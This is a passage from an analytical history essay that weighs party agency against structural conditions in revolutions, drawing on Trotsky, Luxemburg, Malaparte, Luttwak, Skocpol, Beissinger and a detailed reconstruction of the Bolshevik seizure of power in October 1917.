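Trotsky also had a political motive. Lenin had died in January 1924, and two of Trotsky's main rivals, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, had opposed the October rising. Trotsky wrote that a group of experienced Bolsheviks had resisted the decision to take power, and that only Lenin's exceptional influence had saved the revolution from them. If accurate, this account creates a problem for the theory of the party, because it means that discipline failed among the leaders and the result depended on one man.

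Trotsky's logical criticism of Blanqui holds up better. Blanqui saw that bad tactics lead to defeat and wrongly inferred that good tactics would bring victory, mistaking a necessary condition for a sufficient one. Trotsky thought that even a well-organised party has only a few weeks, or at most a few months, in which a rising can work. Shopkeepers, peasants and others between the main classes may support a bold party in a crisis, but they quickly lose patience if it hesitates. Conditions therefore determine when a rising can work, but the party's decisions during that time can still decide the result.

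### Luxemburg and Kautsky

Other Marxists had argued the opposite for years. In *Organizational Questions of the Russian Social Democracy* (1904), Rosa Luxemburg, a leading figure in the Polish and German parties, accused Lenin of bringing Blanqui's methods into a workers' movement. She argued that the most important new tactics in Russia, such as the mass strikes of 1896 and the street demonstrations of 1901, had begun without instructions from any central committee, and that a powerful committee would tend to protect the methods it already knew. Trotsky's account of October partly supports her, because he wrote that every party develops its own conservatism, which is most dangerous when circumstances change suddenly.

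Luxemburg accepted that parties matter. In *The Russian Revolution*, which she wrote in prison in 1918, she praised the Bolsheviks for daring to take power when the moderate socialists would not. But she objected to what followed, and warned that without elections, a free press and open argument, public life would die and a few dozen party leaders would govern. By then she disagreed with Lenin chiefly about who would hold power and how, and much less about whether a disciplined party could seize it.

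Karl Kautsky, the best-known theorist of German Social Democracy, was closer to a structuralist. In *The Road to Power* (1909), he repeated his earlier description of his party as a revolutionary party, but not a party that makes revolutions. He thought it could no more create a revolution than its opponents could prevent one. After the Bolsheviks took power, he argued in *The Dictatorship of the Proletariat* (1918) that Russia was not economically or politically ready for socialism, and that a minority trying to impose it would have to rule by force.

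Kautsky and Luxemburg were both right about the dictatorship, which is evidence that a small organisation's victory shapes the government it sets up. But Kautsky underestimated how long such a government could last. In *The Lessons of the October Experiment* (1925) he wrote that the Bolsheviks' despotism, though apparently stronger than ever, already showed signs of impending collapse. It lasted another 66 years. A disciplined party had built a state able to survive the conditions that he thought made its rule untenable.

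### Malaparte's technique and Trotsky's answer

The Italian writer Curzio Malaparte, a Fascist who later fell out with the regime, went much further than Lenin or Trotsky. In *Coup d'Etat: The Technique of Revolution* (1931), he compared eight examples and concluded that taking over a modern state is a technical matter. He credited Lenin with the strategy of the Bolshevik coup in October and Trotsky with the tactics. Lenin's strategy needed a country in crisis, but Trotsky's tactics, as Malaparte described them, needed only a small trained force that could disable the services on which a government depends. He claimed they would have worked equally well if the experienced French statesman Raymond Poincaré had been in charge instead of Alexander Kerensky, the head of Russia's failing Provisional Government.

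Trotsky answered Malaparte in Copenhagen in November 1932, in a speech published as *In Defence Of October*. Malaparte had written a dialogue in which Trotsky tells Lenin that "the insurrection needs nothing, it is self-sufficing", and Trotsky said the dialogue was invented from beginning to end. He asked what purpose Lenin's strategy served if tactics could succeed anywhere, and why successful revolutions were so rare if a few technical recipes were enough.

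The question about rarity is less damaging than it looks, because Malaparte could have replied that the necessary skill is rare. Trotsky himself blamed most failed revolutions on a shortage of capable parties. Trotsky's account of Russia is a better answer to Malaparte. He listed a decaying ruling class, a middle class with little popular support, peasants who wanted the landlords' land, oppressed nationalities and heavily burdened workers, along with the experience of the failed revolution of 1905 and the strain of the world war. By autumn 1917, he said, peasant revolts had affected 482 of the country's 642 districts. No tactical plan produced those revolts, and they made it much harder for any government to use the countryside against the capital.

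Trotsky argued that these conditions were enough for a revolution to break out, but that the workers also needed the Bolshevik Party to win it. He compared the party to an obstetrician, who may be essential to a birth but cannot cause the pregnancy. However, he went too far when he told the same audience that conditions had made the rising inevitable. That claim is hard to reconcile with his view in 1924 that the revolution might have been lost without Lenin.

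Malaparte's own examples also weaken his thesis. He argued that Trotsky tried similar tactics against Stalin in 1927 and failed because Stalin had organised a technical defence. Historians generally regard these events as opposition demonstrations, not an attempted coup. Even if Malaparte was right, the result depended on how well the government had prepared, which the attackers did not control. This objection leaves room for a more modest claim, that skill sometimes decides the result when the two sides are closely matched.

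### Luttwak's preconditions for a coup

The strategist Edward Luttwak treated the coup as a technique in *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968), but unlike Malaparte, he first asked where it could work. In his definition, plotters infiltrate a small but critical part of the state and use it to separate the government from the rest of the state. They do not need a crowd, because the state supplies the soldiers and officials they use. A coup is also politically neutral, because people of any ideology could carry one out.

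Luttwak named three preconditions. The first is that few people take part in politics, which he associated with economically undeveloped countries. People who have had little influence over one government have little reason to risk their lives resisting the next, and junior officials are used to obeying whoever gives the orders. Where parties, unions and newspapers reach most of the population, many groups can refuse to cooperate with the plotters.

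The country must also be substantially independent of foreign powers. If another state has troops there or great influence over its politics, capturing the government may not give the plotters control. Nigeria's intervention in Benin in December 2025 is only a partial example, because Nigeria did not control Benin.

Luttwak's remaining precondition is a political centre that plotters can seize. Seizing the capital achieves little if real power lies with regional leaders, ethnic groups or large companies that do not take orders from it. He allowed for more than one centre, provided that plotters could identify them all and that the centres were organised on political rather than ethnic lines.

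Luttwak's plotters need a state in which most officials and soldiers still obey, because otherwise there is no machinery to take over. Skocpol, by contrast, looked for states in which they had stopped obeying. A country can therefore be a good target for a coup and a poor candidate for a social revolution, or the reverse.

Chile is a hard case for Luttwak. In 1973 its army overthrew the government of a country with mass parties, strong unions and high electoral turnout. This counts against treating narrow participation as a strict requirement, though one successful coup does not refute the claim that wide participation makes coups harder. Luttwak's preconditions also describe only the opportunity for a coup. They do little to predict whether anyone will attempt one, since officers in a vulnerable country may be content with their government.

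### Guerrillas who create their own conditions

The Argentine revolutionary Ernesto "Che" Guevara concluded from the Cuban Revolution of 1959 that revolutionaries need not wait until every condition for a revolution exists, because an insurrection can create the missing ones. He set out this view, which became known as the foco theory, from the Spanish word for a focal point, in *Guerrilla Warfare* (1960). A guerrilla war of this kind takes years, so it is not a sudden seizure of power. The theory is still relevant to the dispute because Guevara thought a small group could create the conditions that structuralists regard as given.

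The French philosopher Régis Debray developed the argument in *Revolution in the Revolution?* (1967) that a small armed group in the countryside could start a revolution. By surviving, the group would show peasants that the army was not invincible, and government reprisals would turn more of them against the state. The group would gain recruits and eventually become both an army and a political party. Debray compared it to a small motor that starts a larger one, the mass of the people. He expected the fighting to create the party, which Lenin had wanted in place before the rising.

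Neither man ignored conditions entirely. Guevara wrote in 1960 that guerrillas could not succeed against a government that had come to power by some form of popular vote and kept at least an appearance of legality, although he later gave this restriction less weight. Debray, writing about Latin America, took poverty, landlessness and dependence on the United States for granted. Because those conditions were so widespread, success in one country and failure in another must, in his theory, depend mostly on the guerrillas.

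His claim is easier to test than Trotsky's, because it implies that well-led groups should be able to repeat the Cuban result in other Latin American countries with similar problems. Cuba cannot test the theory, since Guevara and Debray based it on the Cuban case. Guevara led an attempt in Bolivia, where soldiers captured and killed him in October 1967, the year Debray's book appeared.

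## Comparisons between countries that had revolutions and countries that did not

Debray thought well-led guerrillas could repeat the Cuban result elsewhere in Latin America, and Skocpol thought a social revolution needs a collapsing state. Both claims have implications for countries that had no revolution, so scholars can test them by comparing those countries with countries that had one.

The usual rules for such comparisons come from John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843). If several guests fall ill after a dinner and the only dish they all ate was the fish, the fish is probably the cause. Mill called this the method of agreement. The evidence is much stronger if two guests ate the same meal, except that only one had the fish, and only that one fell ill. Mill called this the method of difference.

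The strict method of difference requires an investigator to add or remove the suspected cause while leaving everything else unchanged, which nobody can do to a country. Mill, who set out the method, ridiculed people who reasoned about the affairs of nations as if they had run experiments on them. Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004), notes that Skocpol claimed to use the method of difference but at best used the method of agreement twice, once on countries that had revolutions and once on countries that did not. That approach is reliable only if the outcome has a single possible cause, the cause always produces it, and the scholar measures both without error.

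### Skocpol's cases

The table lists Skocpol's main comparisons, largely following the summaries in Geddes's *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990) and Sewell's *Logics of History* (2005). It also includes Russia in 1905, which Skocpol contrasted with 1917.

| Case | Did the old state break down? | Could peasants organise beyond their landlords' reach? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
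| France, 1789 | Yes | Yes | Social revolution |
| Russia, 1917 | Yes | Yes | Social revolution |
| China, 1937–49 | Yes | Yes, in Communist areas | Social revolution |
| China, 1911–37 | Yes | No | Civil wars, but no social revolution |
| England, 1640–88 | Yes | No | Political revolution only |
| Germany, 1848–50 | Partly | No | Political revolution, soon reversed |
| Russia, 1905 | No | Yes | Failed revolution |
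| Prussia, 1807–14 | No | No | Reform from above |
| Japan, 1868–73 | No | No | Reform from above |

Napoleon crushed Prussia's army in 1806, a far worse defeat than any France suffered in the decades before 1789. But Prussian nobles had too little influence over the central government to block reform, so officials rebuilt the state without a revolution. In Japan the shogun's government fell, but reformers from the ruling class soon restored a working administration.

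The two Russian cases, 1905 and 1917, come closest to the method of difference. Peasants with much the same village communes revolted in both years. In 1905 the tsar made peace with Japan while most of his army still obeyed him, and he used the army to put down the revolts. In 1917 Russia was still fighting in the First World War, and the army disintegrated.

Every country in the table that had a social revolution also had a state breakdown, so breakdown looks necessary, though England's experience suggests it is not sufficient. Breakdown looks necessary partly because of the definition: a social revolution includes a rapid change in the structure of the state, which could hardly happen while the old state was working normally. The Russian comparison is more informative because the peasants were ready to revolt both times, and the condition of the army seems to have made the difference.

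The evidence on peasants is weaker. Sewell argues that Skocpol needed a country where military failure and obstructive landlords had brought down the state, but where no social revolution followed because the peasants were not independent. He rejects England and Germany because military defeat did not cause their crises, although this is debatable for England, since a Scottish army had defeated Charles I's forces in 1640. China before 1937 comes closest, but China eventually had a social revolution. Sewell adds that the Chinese Communists may have won control of a territory first and only then made its villages independent of the landlords. If so, a disciplined party created what the table lists as a structural condition.

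The table cannot show who wins after a breakdown, because its entry for Russia in 1917 would be the same whichever radical party had taken power. Skocpol did not choose her cases to test whether organisation decides the winner, which would require comparing strongly and weakly organised parties in similar breakdowns.

### Geddes on choosing cases by their outcome

Skocpol also claimed that foreign pressure, especially defeat in war or the threat of invasion, contributed to virtually every revolutionary crisis. Geddes, an American political scientist, objected that Skocpol had chosen France, Russia and China because they had revolutions, and had then noticed that all three faced foreign threats. Testing whether threats make revolutions more likely also requires counting the threatened countries that had no revolution. France was arguably the most powerful country in the world in the late eighteenth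 century, so if it counts as threatened, its weaker neighbours do too.

For a fairer test, Geddes chose nine other countries that met Skocpol's remaining conditions: Mexico, Guatemala, El Salvador, Honduras, Nicaragua, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia and Paraguay. In all nine, the upper classes had independent wealth from land or mines and a share of political power, and many peasants lived in self-governing villages. She counted a country as threatened only if it had lost a war and had also been invaded or lost territory, and she allowed twenty years for a revolution to follow.

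Geddes found eight such defeats. Only Bolivia's defeat, in 1935, was followed by a revolution, in 1952, so defeat is not enough to cause a revolution. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without a recent defeat. Geddes recognised that foreign pressure may still be necessary, because both countries may have faced milder forms of it that would satisfy Skocpol's theory.

Sekhon noticed that the same figures fit a weaker claim, that defeat makes revolution more likely. A revolution followed one in eight defeats. For comparison, he divided the remaining years into twenty-year blocks and found a revolution in about one block in 18 or one in 34, depending on which countries he included. By this count, defeat makes a revolution roughly two to four times as likely.

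But that difference depends entirely on Bolivia. Sekhon's smaller count has about 44 observations, three of them with revolutions. If defeat had no effect and the three revolutions fell at random, at least one would still follow one of the eight defeats about 46 per cent of the time, or about 28 per cent with his larger count. The Latin American record is therefore too small to establish even the weaker claim. Sekhon also warns that weak states may be more likely both to be attacked and to have revolutions, in which case defeat need not be the cause.

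Geddes's objection is weaker against the claim that state breakdown is necessary for revolution. The direct way to test that claim is to look for a revolution that happened without a breakdown, which means choosing cases by their outcome. Skocpol's test is weak because she examined only three revolutions.

### Burawoy and Sewell on linked revolutions

Sewell and the sociologist Michael Burawoy questioned whether revolutions can serve as experiments. Skocpol had to assume that revolutions are alike and that one does not affect another, just as someone testing fertiliser on several plots of corn has to assume this about the plots.

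Between 1789 and 1917, industry created a large class of factory workers. A revolt by the workers of Petrograd and Moscow may therefore have been necessary for the Russian Revolution, even though France had no such class in 1789. Skocpol dismissed this possibility because the French and Chinese revolutions had not needed a workers' revolt. Burawoy objected that this reasoning holds only if all three revolutions had the same causes, which her comparison was supposed to establish.

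The revolutions also influenced one another. The Bolsheviks studied the French Revolution for lessons, and the Chinese Communists modelled themselves on the Bolsheviks and received direct aid from them. China therefore does not independently confirm Skocpol's theory. These links matter especially for the dispute over agency, because much of what the Chinese took from Russia was a doctrine and a way of organising a party.

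Sewell thought that historians can rarely find societies that are both similar enough to compare and independent of each other. Societies far apart in time and place are unlikely to have copied each other, but they differ in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference mattered. Neighbouring societies are more alike, but they influence each other constantly. Lawson similarly objects that the countries Skocpol used as contrasts were too unlike the three countries whose revolutions she studied to reveal much about causes.

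The political theorist John Dunn reviewed Skocpol's answer to Sewell in *Up the people* (Times Higher Education, 1995). Skocpol replied that people interested in politics have wider questions than a history of any single revolution can answer, and Dunn agreed that careful comparison has no sensible substitute. Sewell still found her explanation of revolutions powerful, but he thought its strength came mainly from her step-by-step accounts of how each state fell, and much less from the experimental logic she claimed to follow.

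### Iran in 1979

Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi fled Iran in January 1979 after 16 months of protests. On 1 February Ayatollah Khomeini, a cleric and leading opponent of the shah, returned from exile to crowds that Lawson estimates at three million. Ten days later the army declared itself neutral, and what remained of the old government fell.

In *Rentier state and Shi'a Islam in the Iranian Revolution*, Skocpol (1982) admitted that the revolution had surprised her and the other supposed experts. The shah's army and police had more than 300,000 men and had not lost a war, yet they became ineffective. Skocpol had written three years earlier that revolutions are not made, but she now conceded that if any revolution had been "deliberately 'made' by a mass-based social movement", it was this one.

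Skocpol tried to repair her theory by starting again with the state. Iran was a rentier state, funded mainly by income from a resource such as oil rather than by taxes. Its government could spend freely without bargaining with any social class, but this also left it with few reliable allies in a crisis. Traditional urban communities, including the merchants of the bazaars, had their own money and organisations, and they played the role that peasant villages had played in France and Russia. Shi'a Islam gave the opposition a network for spreading messages and a moral language for resisting the shah. She thought religion could sustain a revolution when a vulnerable state faced groups with solidarity, independence and resources, but could not cause one by itself.

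This version keeps part of the original theory, because people still need a vulnerable state and room to organise, but the order of events is different. In France, the government's finances and authority failed first, and the popular revolts followed. In Iran, mass protests and strikes came first and did much to break the army. The Iranian state did eventually break down, so the case is consistent with the claim that breakdown is necessary. But it also shows that revolutionaries can largely cause the breakdown themselves, in which case the breakdown no longer explains why they won.

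Oil income does not supply the missing explanation, because the monarchies of Saudi Arabia and Kuwait also lived on oil and survived. Skocpol herself credited the Iranian clergy with giving the poor of Tehran the "moral will" to keep protesting under armed repression. Dunn remarked that an explanation could hardly be more voluntarist, or dependent on people's will and choices. *Skocpol on the 1979 revolution in Iran* (2014) concludes that scholars should look for smaller mechanisms that recur in different revolutions instead of a standard set of causes.

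In *The Unthinkable Revolution in Iran* (2004), the sociologist Charles Kurzman went further. He examined political, organisational, cultural, economic and military explanations for the revolution and found that none fully accounted for it. The mosque network, for example, was not ready for revolutionary use at the start, because many senior clerics at first urged caution and Khomeini's supporters had to win control of it as the protests grew. In October 1978 a secret CIA analysis concluded that the shah would remain in power for the foreseeable future, but he was gone about a hundred days later. Kurzman used interviews and other first-hand accounts to argue that all but a few Iranians had also considered a revolution unthinkable until it happened.

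Interviews years later are uncertain evidence of what people had expected, although the CIA wrote its forecast down at the time. Surprise is also compatible with structural causes, since a theory can identify a vulnerable country without predicting when its government will fall. Kurzman's argument about the state is harder for a structuralist to answer. In a 1996 article, he found that the shah's government had not weakened by the usual structural measures when people began to see a chance of success. They responded to the opposition's apparent strength, which grew as more people joined. If Kurzman is right, the decisive change in 1978 was in the opposition and in what Iranians expected of one another.

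### Guerrilla wars in Latin America

Millions of Iranians took part in their revolution, so it is poor evidence of what a small disciplined group can do. The Latin American guerrilla wars are better evidence because many groups tried similar methods against different kinds of government. The sociologist Timothy Wickham-Crowley compared the guerrilla movements of 1956 to 1990 in *Guerrillas and Revolution in Latin America* (1992), which Chamberlain (2007) summarises.

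Wickham-Crowley asked whether the guerrillas had peasant support, whether they had substantial military strength, and whether the United States had withdrawn its support from the government. He also asked whether the guerrillas faced what he called a patrimonial praetorian regime, a personal dictatorship in which the ruler treats the state as his property and the army as his guard. He then worked out which combinations of answers were associated with victory.

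Latin American guerrillas won only where they had peasant support and military strength, faced a personal dictator, and the United States had stopped supporting him, as in Cuba in 1959 and Nicaragua in 1979. The type of regime mattered because a personal dictator had often alienated the middle and upper classes as well as the poor. Guerrillas could then form a broad alliance against him, which made it harder for the United States to keep supporting him. Guerrillas with peasant support failed to take power when they faced an elected government or a collective military dictatorship, whether or not the United States stood by the government. In Bolivia, Argentina and several other countries, the guerrillas lacked both peasant support and military strength.

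Guevara was a commander in Cuba and led the Bolivian campaign, so comparing the two keeps part of the leadership the same.

| | Cuba, 1956–59 | Bolivia, 1966–67 |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Fulgencio Batista, who took power in a coup in 1952 | René Barrientos, a general who won an election in 1966 |
| Peasants | Growing support in the eastern mountains | Almost no support |
| Urban allies | An underground movement and much of the middle class | Little help, because the Communist Party's leader refused to back the campaign |
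| United States | Stopped arms shipments to the government in 1958 | Trained the army unit that captured Guevara |

Bolivia had a social revolution in 1952. *The Cuban Revolution and Latin America* recounts that peasants seized much of the farmland, the government nationalised the tin mines, and the Indian majority gained the vote. Debray had treated landlessness as common to the region, but many Bolivian peasants now had land and little reason to fight the government. Guevara's campaign there also broke his own 1960 rule against starting a guerrilla war under an elected government.

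Conditions therefore explain much of the difference between Cuba and Bolivia, but not necessarily all of it. Guevara's force in Bolivia had about fifty fighters, many of them foreigners, and it soon lost contact with its few supporters in the cities. A defender of the foco theory could blame the defeat on these failures of organisation, although a well-organised group would still have had to persuade the same peasants.

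Nicaragua gives a better test of whether organisation mattered. Between 1958 and 1963, guerrillas were too weak to threaten the Somoza family's rule, but in 1979 the Sandinista guerrillas overthrew it. The type of regime had not changed, while the guerrillas had become much stronger. Other things had also changed, including American policy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of organisation. Similar dictatorships in Haiti and Paraguay faced no strong guerrilla movement and also survived. In Wickham-Crowley's cases, vulnerable dictatorships fell to revolution only when an organised group was able to challenge them.

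However, two victories are few cases from which to identify a winning combination. Military strength is also partly a result of success, because people are more willing to join a movement that seems to be winning. A scholar who measures a movement's strength at its peak may therefore treat strength that came from winning as a cause of the victory.

Like Skocpol's revolutions, the guerrilla wars were not independent of one another. Wickham-Crowley (2014), in *Two "Waves" of Guerrilla-Movement Organizing in Latin America, 1956–1990*, finds that Castro's victory set off imitations across Latin America within a year. According to *The Cuban Revolution and Latin America*, the region's generals knew that Castro had dissolved Cuba's armed forces when he came to power. This gave them a strong reason to defeat later guerrillas early, so Guevara probably faced a better-prepared opponent in Bolivia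 than he had in Cuba.

Vulnerable governments were also rare. The Nation counts only four dictatorships left in Latin America when Castro took power, in Haiti, the Dominican Republic, Nicaragua and Paraguay, and only Nicaragua's later fell to guerrillas. Since many more groups were willing to fight, the type of government explains much of where guerrillas won, although they also needed strength of their own.

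### Beissinger's revolutionary episodes since 1900

The political scientist Mark Beissinger thought the study of revolution had relied too heavily on a few famous cases. For *The Revolutionary City* (2022), he collected data on 345 revolutionary episodes between 1900 and 2014, including failures. He counts an episode as revolutionary if large numbers of a country's own people besiege its government to replace the regime and substantially change politics or society. The data therefore leave out coups and small conspiracies, and cannot show whether a few plotters can take power without a crowd.

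Beissinger said in an interview, *Revolutions have succeeded more often in our time* (Laczó 2022), that social revolutions make up less than a quarter of all revolutionary episodes and that almost no new ones have occurred since the mid-1990s. Even if Skocpol's theory is correct for social revolutions, it covers a minority of revolutions.

Before 1985, 70 per cent of revolutionary episodes in cities were armed, but since then 73 per cent have been unarmed, according to an LSE article (2024) on Beissinger's research. Beissinger attributes the change largely to the growth of cities. The urban share of the world's population rose from 13 per cent in 1900 to 57 per cent in 2023. Governments have many soldiers and police in their capitals, but their offices are there too, within reach of a crowd. When hundreds of thousands of people gather nearby, a government may hesitate to shoot for fear of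 bringing even more into the streets.

The most common modern type of revolution is what Beissinger calls the urban civic revolution, an attempt to overthrow an abusive government by gathering as many people as possible in central public spaces. It accounts for about two-fifths of revolutionary episodes since 1985 and has succeeded unusually often. These revolutions tend to happen in lower-middle and middle-income countries with corrupt, repressive governments and long-serving leaders. Poverty, inequality and underdevelopment are associated with social revolutions but not with urban civic ones, according to International Policy Digest's review of Beissinger's book.

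This finding counts against any single list of structural causes, but not against structural explanation in general. Beissinger (2023), in *The Evolving Study of Revolution*, argues that the conditions for revolution vary with the period, the revolutionaries' aims and the social groups involved. He still finds that revolutions mostly occur where one would expect them. He compares them to hurricanes, which form over warm seas in particular parts of the world, although most tropical disturbances die out. Many countries have had the right conditions and plausible triggers without a revolution, and Beissinger attributes the difference to the interaction between governments and their opponents.

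The data also conflict with Lenin and Trotsky's belief that a revolution needs a disciplined party to win. Urban civic revolutions usually depend on coalitions that form within days or weeks, and some have no leaders. Surveys from Ukraine, Egypt and Tunisia suggest that participants had very different political views and were united mainly by opposition to the people in power. Such a coalition can remove a ruler but may struggle to decide who governs next, which was Trotsky's main concern. In Egypt, crowds brought down President Hosni Mubarak in February 2011, and in July 2013 the army removed his elected successor and took control.

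## Reconstructions of single cases in Russia and Germany

A comparison of countries reduces Russia in 1917 to a few yes-or-no answers. A historian who follows the same events day by day can find out who gave an order, whether soldiers obeyed it, and whether they had changed sides before it reached them. Social scientists call this method process tracing. The sequence matters because a cause has to come before its effect. If Lenin's command gave the Bolsheviks control of Petrograd, for example, the government should still have controlled the city when he issued it.

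Single cases can also mislead. Winners like to claim they planned everything, and losers often agree, because losing to a conspiracy is less painful than losing to public opinion. In 1920 the Soviet authorities restaged the capture of the Winter Palace with thousands of performers, making the assault far grander than the real one. Even simple records are unreliable. The minutes of the Bolshevik Central Committee for 10 October 1917 list twelve people present and a vote of ten to two. Yet an editors' note in Lenin's *Collected Works*, written when Trotsky was an official enemy, lists him as abstaining, which is impossible because all twelve voted. Historians who know the outcome also tend to pick out the steps that led to it, and a single case cannot show how often the same steps failed to produce that outcome.

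### From the fall of the tsar to the Kornilov affair

Russia still used the old calendar in 1917, thirteen days behind the Western one, and the Russian dates here follow it. On 23 February, International Women's Day, the socialist groups of Petrograd planned leaflets, speeches and perhaps a demonstration or two, according to New Politics. Women textile workers went on strike instead and called out the men in the bigger factories. Within two days the strike was general. On 26 February troops fired on the crowds, and the next morning one regiment after another mutinied.

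The soldiers' behaviour decided the outcome of the February 1917 revolution, as it had in 1905. In his essay *The Petrograd Garrison and the Bolshevik Seizure of Power*, the historian Alexander Rabinowitch puts the garrison at 215,000 to 300,000 men in and around the city that month. The men of the old guards regiments had died at the front, and their replacements were mostly poorly trained peasants, along with war-weary convalescents. The fighting killed or wounded about 1,400 people. The generals then advised Nicholas II to abdicate, and he did on 2 March. Trotsky later credited rank-and-file Bolshevik workers with the decisive role in the streets, but no party had set a date or drawn up a plan.

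The Provisional Government, which ran the ministries, now shared power uneasily with the Petrograd Soviet, which the soldiers trusted. The Soviet's Order Number One put weapons under the control of elected soldiers' committees and told units to ignore official military orders that contradicted the Soviet's. The Soviet also made the government promise not to send the garrison's rebel troops away. As a result, the government could not command the soldiers in the capital from its first week.

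The Bolsheviks were then a small minority in the Soviet. By late April they had 79,000 members, 15,000 of them in Petrograd, according to Trotsky's *The History of the Russian Revolution*. At the first national congress of soviets in June they had 105 delegates, against 248 for the Mensheviks, their more moderate Marxist rivals, and 285 for the Socialist Revolutionaries, the main peasant party. But they worked harder than anyone else to win over the garrison. Their Military Organisation, a semi-independent branch for soldiers, ran a club and a newspaper with a circulation of 50,000, half of it in the garrison.

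On 3 July the First Machine Gun Regiment, which had orders to send men and weapons to the front, began a rising with help from Military Organisation members and demanded that the Soviet take power. The Bolshevik Central Committee had not wanted the rising and agreed to lead it only late and reluctantly. For a time almost nobody in the garrison would defend the government, but several regiments that had been among the first to mutiny in February stayed in barracks, and the Soviet's leaders refused the power the crowd offered them. The government then released evidence purporting to show that Lenin was a German agent. This, and news that loyal troops were coming from the front, brought neutral regiments over to its side. These July Days left about 400 people dead or wounded, and Lenin went into hiding for 111 days.

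In late August General Lavr Kornilov, the army's commander-in-chief, sent troops towards Petrograd. Railway workers held up the trains, agitators talked to the soldiers, and the advance collapsed without a battle. To defend itself, the government had to release Bolshevik prisoners and let the Soviet's supporters have weapons. Soldiers knew that Kerensky, by now prime minister, had negotiated with Kornilov beforehand about restoring the death penalty and the officers' authority, and they lost whatever loyalty they still felt towards him. Within about two weeks the Bolsheviks had won majorities in the Petrograd and Moscow soviets. Their party congress that summer had claimed some 240,000 members, a rough figure but a plausible sign of how fast the party was growing.

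### October 1917

In mid-September Lenin wrote from Finland demanding an immediate rising and listing its targets, including the telephone and telegraph exchanges and the Peter and Paul Fortress. His colleagues ignored him. Nikolai Bukharin, one of those colleagues, claimed in 1921 that the Central Committee had voted unanimously to burn the letters, but the published minutes record a decision to keep one copy of each.

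Lenin returned to Petrograd and put his case in person on 10 October. The minutes, printed in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *On the Eve of the Revolution*, show how little had been prepared. Moisei Uritskii told the meeting that the workers had 40,000 rifles, which he called nothing, and that he had no great hopes for the garrison after July. The committee still voted ten to two, with Zinoviev and Kamenev against, for a resolution that put an armed rising "on the order of the day" but named no date or commander.

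Five days later the party's Petersburg Committee asked its district representatives about the mood of workers and soldiers. Eight of the nineteen reported that people were ready to fight, six could not say, and five reported no wish to come out. One district organiser said that the masses would act if the Soviet asked them to, but that few would do so for the party. On 16 October a larger meeting confirmed the resolution by 19 votes to 2 with 4 abstentions, according to Project 1917. Two days later, Kamenev all but announced the plan in a newspaper.

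The government gave the Bolsheviks an opportunity by ordering much of the garrison to prepare for the front, supposedly to defend Petrograd from the Germans. The soldiers concluded that Kerensky wanted to be rid of them. On 9 October the Soviet decided to set up a committee to monitor these troop movements. This became the Military Revolutionary Committee, which the Bolsheviks dominated. Between 21 and 23 October it sent its own commissars to the regiments, which it told to obey no order without its approval. Most units accepted this, and the government lost command of perhaps 150,000 men with almost no shooting.

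Early on 24 October Kerensky closed two Bolshevik newspapers. The committee sent soldiers to reopen them, and during the day its supporters secured most of the bridges and the telegraph office, always in the name of defending the Soviet. That evening Lenin left his hiding place without the Central Committee's permission. By his bodyguard's account, a government patrol stopped the two men and took them for drunks. Lenin reached the Soviet's headquarters around midnight. Before dawn the committee's forces went openly on the offensive, and by morning they held the railway stations, the State Bank and the telephone exchange. At ten o'clock Lenin announced that the government had fallen.

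The ministers were still in the Winter Palace. About 3,000 cadets, Cossacks and women soldiers had gathered to defend it, but many left during the day. The cruiser Aurora fired a blank round that evening, and the attackers arrested the ministers at about two the next morning. About half a dozen people died in the taking of the palace, whereas the fighting in Moscow lasted a week and killed several hundred. Trotsky later estimated that no more than 25,000 to 30,000 people had taken an active part in Petrograd.

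### Pipes against Rabinowitch

The historian Richard Pipes treats these numbers as an almost complete account of October. He called it "the capture of governmental power by a small minority", a phrase quoted on Penguin Random House's page for *The Russian Revolution* (1991). According to Publishers Weekly's review of *A Concise History of the Russian Revolution*, he saw October as a tight conspiracy that gave the appearance of mass participation but involved almost none.

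Rabinowitch (2010) grew up among Russian exiles in America who agreed that October had been a military coup by fanatics with German money. He started his research believing this, but changed his mind when the sources on July showed the party's own soldiers defying its leaders. He then supposed that the Bolsheviks succeeded in October because they had tightened their discipline after July, but found that discipline had stayed loose. Members still argued openly, and local leaders still passed on what workers and soldiers would accept. He thinks this saved the party in September, when obeying Lenin would have led to a worse defeat than July's.

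A historian who twice finds the opposite of what he expected is more credible, though he can still be wrong. The minutes support his account of the party. It shelved Lenin's letters, voted for a rising without setting a date, and read about its plans in the newspaper, so it was hardly the disciplined body he had called for in 1902. The same evidence counts against Pipes's remark in 1992 that the coup was so surreptitious that Lenin would not let his plans be put on paper. Swain (2017) disputes that remark in *The Centenary of the Russian Revolution*. Lenin had put a good deal on paper in September, and while secrecy may have protected details, it did not hide the intention to seize power.

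Pipes and Rabinowitch differ more seriously over what happened between 21 and 24 October. Pipes reads the talk of defending the Soviet as camouflage for an attack, and Trotsky gave him good grounds for doing so. In *The Lessons of October*, Trotsky wrote that the outcome was at least three-quarters settled once the Bolsheviks had opposed the transfer of the garrison and placed their own commissars in the regiments, and he was proud that they had done this under cover of legality. Rabinowitch accepts that Bolshevik leaders wanted the government gone, but argues that they adopted a defensive strategy because their supporters would not have followed any other.

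These readings are compatible, because the Bolsheviks deceived the government and also needed the disguise to keep the support of their own side. If soldiers would turn out for the Soviet but not for the party, the party's freedom to act depended on an institution that most of its supporters expected several parties to share.

The small number of participants is weaker evidence for Pipes than it looks. It measures only how many people attacked, and the more remarkable fact is how few defended the government. Some 120,000 soldiers did nothing for either side. They could have been indifferent or quietly approving, so we cannot judge how popular the Bolsheviks were from the numbers in the streets.

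Votes are better evidence of the Bolsheviks' support. In the elections to the Constituent Assembly, which began on 12 November, they won about a quarter of the national vote and 175 of the 715 seats, against 370 for the Socialist Revolutionaries. They did far better in the places where power was at stake that autumn. They won about 45 per cent of the vote in Petrograd and, on the fronts nearest the capital, more than half of the soldiers' votes on the northern front and about two-thirds on the western. The Assembly met for a single day in January 1918 before the Bolsheviks closed it by force.

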